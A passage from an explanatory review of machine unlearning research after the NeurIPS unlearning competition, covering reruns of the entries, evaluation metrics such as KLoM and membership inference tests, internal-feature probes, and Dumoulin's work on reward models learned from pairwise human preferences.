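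Dumoulin and his coauthors conceded that the entries had "a strong advantage". To compensate, they chose each published method's settings by the final score, averaged over ten measurements, which would take too much computation for most people who want to use these methods. This makes it less likely that bad settings explain the gap. But the entrants had been free to redesign their methods, which a search over settings can't do. The search also seems to have left out finetuning, which in the contest made only one pass over the retain set.

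They also noted that other researchers may have built their methods for uses where a different measure is more suitable or a simpler one is enough. This limits the claim, since someone correcting mislabeled data, for example, may not care whether an attack can distinguish the model from a retrained one.

Some of the seven entries could also have reached the top by luck, since they were the best of more than a thousand. The new evaluation mostly deals with this, because it used new models and a new division of the faces. The narrow range of tests is a harder objection to answer. The authors used one kind of network and two datasets, partly because the evaluation takes so much computation, and they left other networks and forget sets to future work. The evidence for progress on the contest's own problem is therefore good, but the FEMNIST results give little reason to expect the same ranking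 elsewhere.

### Reruns by other researchers

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested the methods much more widely, comparing 18 of them, including the contest's top seven. They used five image datasets and two networks, in nine combinations. One network was the ResNet-18 from the contest, and the other was a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tried 300 settings of each method per combination, then applied the method to ten different original models. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images rather than all the images of particular people.

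They used two main measures. One adds up the gaps between the unlearned model's accuracy and a retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets. The other measures how poorly a simple membership inference attack distinguishes forgotten images from unseen ones. For each measure and combination, they sorted the methods into best, middle and worst groups. The table shows how often some of the methods reached the best group.

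| Method | Accuracy close to retraining | Resistance to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kookmin | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Fifth-place entry | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Finetuning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Seif | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Sebastian | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SalUn | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fanchuan | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| SCRUB | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Fanchuan ranked in the middle, about level with SalUn, a published method. This fits its poor result on FEMNIST. The fifth-place entry, which Triantafillou and colleagues had to leave out, was one of the two most resistant to the attack. It swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the convolutional layers, then trains on the retain set. On ResNet-18 it was on average 10.6 times as fast as retraining, compared with 5.3 times for Kookmin. On CIFAR-10, both also resisted a stronger attack that treats each image separately.

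Kookmin ranked first and was reliable across most of the tests, but in each of the nine combinations at least one other method matched or beat it on both measures. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Kookmin's accuracy on test images was only 38%, compared with 55% for a retrained model, while Fanchuan matched the retrained model almost exactly.

The most surprising result in Cadet and colleagues' comparison is that finetuning, which had the lowest F in the 2024 paper, tied for first place on accuracy. They tuned it as thoroughly as the other methods, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest may be due to the measures used. Closeness in average accuracy is the kind of evidence that Triantafillou and colleagues had found misleading, so finetuning could do well on it and still get a poor F. Which result matters depends on why someone wants to unlearn.

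Kleiman and colleagues used the top three entries to study whether unlearning could skip some of the data. They ranked training examples by influence, roughly how much the model's predictions would change if it had trained without that example. They then ran the methods without the least influential ones. On CIFAR-10, skipping 60% of the forget set reduced Fanchuan's running time only from 60.7 to 53.6 seconds. Skipping half of the retain set as well cut it to 29.6 seconds. Kookmin's time fell from 24.0 to 11.6 seconds, and its accuracy on the retain set fell from 100% to 97.3%.

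So the saving of about half comes mainly from the retain set, where these methods do most of their training. The saving also depends on the data, and was only about 5% for Fanchuan and 10% for Kookmin on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, so each image matters more.

Finding the low-influence examples also takes time. The scoring method in these experiments needed about seven hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to score CIFAR-10. At a saving of 31 seconds per run, Fanchuan would have to run more than 800 times to recover those hours. Another method takes almost no extra time, but it needs information saved during the original training.

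It is less clear that the method forgets as well when it skips examples. On CIFAR-10, Kleiman and colleagues found that Fanchuan's contest score, F, was 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 after skipping 60% of it, a difference within the error margins. But they used only 20 pairs of models, and with so few, an image scores at least 0.03 under the contest's rules unless the attack separates the two groups perfectly. An average of 0.02 therefore suggests that the attack separated them perfectly on many images even when the method skipped nothing, so the score had little room to get worse.

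Most of the paper's membership inference attacks did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, with or without the skipped images. But one attack that combined several features of the model's output told forgotten images from test images with about 96% accuracy for both Fanchuan and Kookmin, again regardless of skipping. The results include no retrained model for comparison, so the attack could have picked up a trace of the forgotten images or just a difference between the two sets.

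## Later work on forgetting and on human preferences, 2024 to 2026

How closely an unlearned model needs to match a retrained one depends on why someone wants it to forget. In the competition's privacy scenario, people may not want anyone to find out that the company ever had their photographs, while someone correcting faulty data mostly needs the errors to stop. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) also lists poisoned data, copyright infringement and the alignment of language models among the uses of unlearning. If the aim is to stop harmful behavior, matching a retrained model perfectly may not be enough, because that model could still have learned the behavior from the remaining examples.

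### Data that owners may withdraw

Some people no longer want a company to train on their data, for reasons other than privacy. Sepahvand, Dumoulin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning*, argued that definitions of unlearning designed for privacy are too strict for this case. They imagined a company that adapts a pretrained image network to a new task using a small dataset, some of which the data owners may withdraw. The company could train on everything and unlearn later, or it could leave out every image that might be withdrawn and accept lower accuracy. Sepahvand and colleagues proposed using those images only to choose substitutes for them.

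The substitutes come from a collection that nobody will withdraw, which was ImageNet in the experiments. The pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers. For each class in the new task, the method measures the similarity between every ImageNet image and every image at risk by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It averages these similarities for each ImageNet image, keeps the images with the highest averages and replaces their labels with that of the new class. The network then trains on the substitutes and on any images with permanent permission. When an owner withdraws an image, the company doesn't have to change the model, because the model never trained on it.

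This does not count as exact unlearning under the usual definition. Without the withdrawn images, the company might have chosen other substitutes and ended up with a different model. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore adapted a looser definition by Dziugaite, Haghifam and Roy, called relative unlearning. It separates the choices that a developer makes by looking at the full dataset S from the training that follows, and compares two models:

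unlearned model = unlearn(train(S, choices(S)), forget set)

reference model = train(S without the forget set, choices(S))

The two models must be as close as epsilon and delta require, but the reference model keeps the choices that depended partly on the forget set. Here, those choices are the list of substitutes. Both models train on the same substitutes and the same permanent images, so they match exactly and the unlearning step doesn't need to do anything.

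The withdrawn images may still influence the model, and the definition can't rule this out because almost anything could count as a choice. If the choices included a copy of the whole dataset, a model trained on that copy would count as having forgotten the dataset. Sepahvand and colleagues note that the definition's strictness depends on what the choices may contain, and a list of ImageNet images reveals far less than a copy of the dataset would.

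Their main reply is that the method is not meant for privacy. An owner might forbid direct training but still allow indirect uses, such as checking a model's accuracy, to keep benefiting from a model that works well on data like theirs. This is reasonable if the owner has agreed, but it doesn't help someone who wants the data to have no influence. The method does have one advantage for privacy, because it never changes the model. Attackers can sometimes identify deleted data by comparing a model before and after deletion, even when the company retrains from scratch.

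Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Sepahvand and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and 1,000 training images from each of eight datasets. When every image was at risk, the substitutes worked almost as well as the real images for cat and dog breeds and for a collection of common objects. A clear gap remained for flowers and a set of satellite images, and the substitutes gave no benefit for house numbers or a set of aerial scenes. The choice of substitutes also mattered, since randomly chosen ImageNet images did much worse on most of the datasets.

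Adding substitutes helped most when only a few images had permanent permission. The gain was also larger for datasets that resembled ImageNet, which contains many dogs. Sepahvand and colleagues kept the datasets small partly so that leaving out the images at risk would hurt accuracy, a condition that favors their method. Their method did no worse than two approximate unlearning methods on house numbers, and much better on cats and dogs.

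The competition's score would be the wrong test for this method because it compares models with ones made without any benefit from the forget set, and this method allows that benefit by design.

### Tests that compare outputs

For privacy, the retrained model remained the usual standard, and researchers looked for better ways to compare models with it. Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM (KL divergence of margins). The margin is how strongly a model favors the correct class for an image, and KLoM measures how different the distribution of margins is between many unlearned models and many retrained ones. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. For two bell curves of equal width whose centers are d standard deviations apart, it equals d²/2, so a gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.125 and a gap of two gives 2.

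KLoM closely resembles the competition's forgetting quality, F. Both compare outputs one image at a time and need many retrained models. But Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% of images exceed, as well as the average, so a few badly exposed images are less likely to be masked by many easy ones. They also calculate KLoM for retained and unseen images, which measures damage to the rest of the model in the same units.

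They designed KLoM partly to fix a flaw in U-LiRA, a test of whether an attacker can tell forgotten images from unseen ones. A method that ruins the model until it guesses at random would pass U-LiRA, because the model would guess on both kinds of image. F avoids this flaw because it also compares the model with retrained ones.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, used KLoM to test gradient ascent, one of the simplest ideas in unlearning. The method reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. They compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, mainly on CIFAR-10, and tried ascent both alone and with repair steps on the retain set. Most runs either hardly changed the original model or broke it. In one of the few successes, forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation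 as retraining.

Part of the problem is that gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The error on a forgotten image should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but that level differs from image to image, and nobody knows it without retraining. With a forget set of only ten random images, some runs did look successful, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the scores.

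The paper also gives a simple argument about random forget sets. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set, so it should do about equally well on both. For a random forget set of n images, the probability that the two accuracies differ by at least e is no more than

2 × exp(−2 × n × e²)

With 1,000 images, there is at most a 1.3% chance that a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by 5 percentage points or more. Pushing forget-set accuracy far below test accuracy therefore moves a model away from a retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting with correlated data, combining gradient ascent with descent can move a model in the opposite direction from retraining, which is worse than leaving it unchanged.

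These results concern methods, not the competition's score, and the experiments did not include the winning entries. Fanchuan, the winner, at least starts with a definite target, which is equal probabilities for every age group. But a retrained model wouldn't give equal probabilities, so the later rounds have to correct this.

### Which examples to test

The choice of forgotten images also affects how well a method seems to work. Networks memorize some images much more than others, so a random sample usually contains few that are easy to attack. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran an attack on ordinary trained models to find heavily memorized images. They then mixed these with images that the models had barely memorized, had the model forget both kinds, and attacked only the memorized ones.

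They measured what percentage of the forgotten images the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of the images the model had never seen. Guessing would identify 1%. The table gives averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10 for SCRUB, one of the published methods from the 2024 comparison.

| Forgotten images that the attacker targets | U-LiRA attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one class | 1.13% | 1.7% |
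| Memorized images mixed with others | 8.6% | 11.8% |

Changing the targets made much more difference than improving the attack. With L1 Sparse, another published method, the attacker identified less than 2% in all four cases, so a harder test does not make every method look bad. But L1 Sparse correctly classified only 45% of the memorized images in the retain set, compared with 96% for a retrained model, although its accuracy on the whole retain set was still 95%.

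Naderloui and colleagues tested published methods, not the competition's score, but their finding is relevant to interpreting it. F is an average, so a few memorized faces in the forget set would hardly change it. The score's accuracy terms would not reflect most of the damage to memorized faces in the retain set.

### What counts as a retrained model

The competition's score is more directly exposed to a problem that Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) described in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used simplified versions of several methods to make it forget ten images. They then tested whether the resulting networks' outputs differed from those of retrained models. As a check, they also tested networks trained without the ten images, but with a different batch size or for half as many steps.

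These networks had nothing to forget, yet three of the four statistical tests distinguished them from the standard retrained models in every trial. When Ribero and colleagues allowed an epsilon of 0.1, their test still flagged the networks with half the training steps in every trial and those with the other batch size in 40% of trials. So an unlearned model can fail because it resembles a model retrained with different settings. F has the same weakness, since its retrained models all use the same settings, but it gives full points up to an epsilon of 0.5, which may allow for some of the harmless differences.

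They solved this by also comparing the unlearned model with the original. A model fails the new test only if there is good evidence that it is closer to the original than to the retrained model. Both kinds of harmless network passed, as did Random Label. Finetuning, pruning and a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set failed every time. Because the implementations were simplified, these results are not a fair ranking of the methods.

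The new test is also rather lenient. A model that has moved just over halfway from the original to the retrained one should pass. Because a method passes unless the evidence shows it has failed, using fewer models makes it easier for a bad method to pass.

*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), a post for Google, presents needing fewer samples as a main advantage of the new method, but the evidence comes from auditing differential privacy. With 5,000 samples, the method found the violation in one deliberately faulty privacy mechanism in 17.5% of trials, while an earlier tool never found it. For another faulty mechanism, the rates were 99.5% and 1%. A similar reduction would be very useful in unlearning, where every sample can require another trained model. But the three-way unlearning test relies on an older statistic, so it does not show that unlearning audits need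 fewer models.

### Traces inside the network

All of these tests use only a model's outputs. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined the features that a network computes just before its final layer. They had image classifiers forget a whole class, such as one of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Many methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero, the same as in a retrained model. Gao and colleagues then trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on the network's existing features, using labeled images of every class. This tested whether the features still separated the forgotten class from the others. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class.

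| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random Label | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The retrained network reached 77.4% without ever having seen the class. Features that a network learns from cats and horses also help it recognize dogs. Only the difference of about 15 points between the retrained network and Random Label, which reached 92.5%, could be a trace of the forgotten images. SCRUB and NegGrad+ scored below the retrained network, as did every unlearning method that Gao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model retains information about the forgotten images, unless it exceeds the accuracy of a retrained model.

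In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared the internal features of unlearned networks with those of ten retrained networks, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. On images of the forgotten class, another retrained network scored 0.800. SCRUB scored only 0.517, lower than the original model's 0.580, even though it had zero accuracy on that class and almost 99% on the rest. This comparison is better evidence of a mismatch because it allows for the normal variation between retrained networks.

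Yong and colleagues proved that two networks can give identical outputs while their internal features differ, so a mismatch in features does not necessarily mean that a network remembers the forgotten data. For example, doubling every feature and halving the weights applied to them leaves the outputs unchanged, although their similarity measure ignores this particular change. But they also report that unlearned networks quickly relearned the forgotten class from a few images, which suggests that some of the mismatch is useful information.

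In principle, the proof applies to the competition's score and to KLoM, since both use only outputs. The experiments in the two papers show only that a network can pass tests of accuracy, or a simple membership inference attack, and still differ internally from a retrained one. They do not show that such a network would get a good F, which is much harder to achieve than zero accuracy on a class.

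The same split appears in language models that answer questions about images. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), 170 unlearned models remained usable. Of these, 132 moved closer to a retrained model in accuracy, a weaker measure than F, but 159 moved farther from it internally. For text, Khan and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that evaluations can be inconclusive because the test itself supplies information or because the result depends on the task.

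### Learning from human preferences

Dumoulin's work closest to AI alignment concerns how language models learn what people want. Developers often show people two answers and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer x a score r(x) and predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, asked what a reward model learns from such preferences. Suppose a person has a probability distribution p over possible answers and prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The reward model's formula for preferences has the same form, so with enough data the best reward is the logarithm of p plus a constant. If the person chooses A over B three times out of four, A's reward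 ends up higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1.

This result depends on the assumption about how people choose. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people rating coffees at different temperatures, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot. The data did not record who had made each choice. A model that assumed one person had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither liked. When they repeated the experiment with one simulated rater who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, the model wrote many of medium length. They could separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

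*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which Dumoulin co-wrote, gives each person a separate reward, built as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

reward for a person = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + ...

In the coffee example, one feature might be high for iced coffee and another for hot coffee, and each drinker would put most of the weight on a different one. Fitting those weights requires data showing which choices came from the same person, which the coffee data left out.
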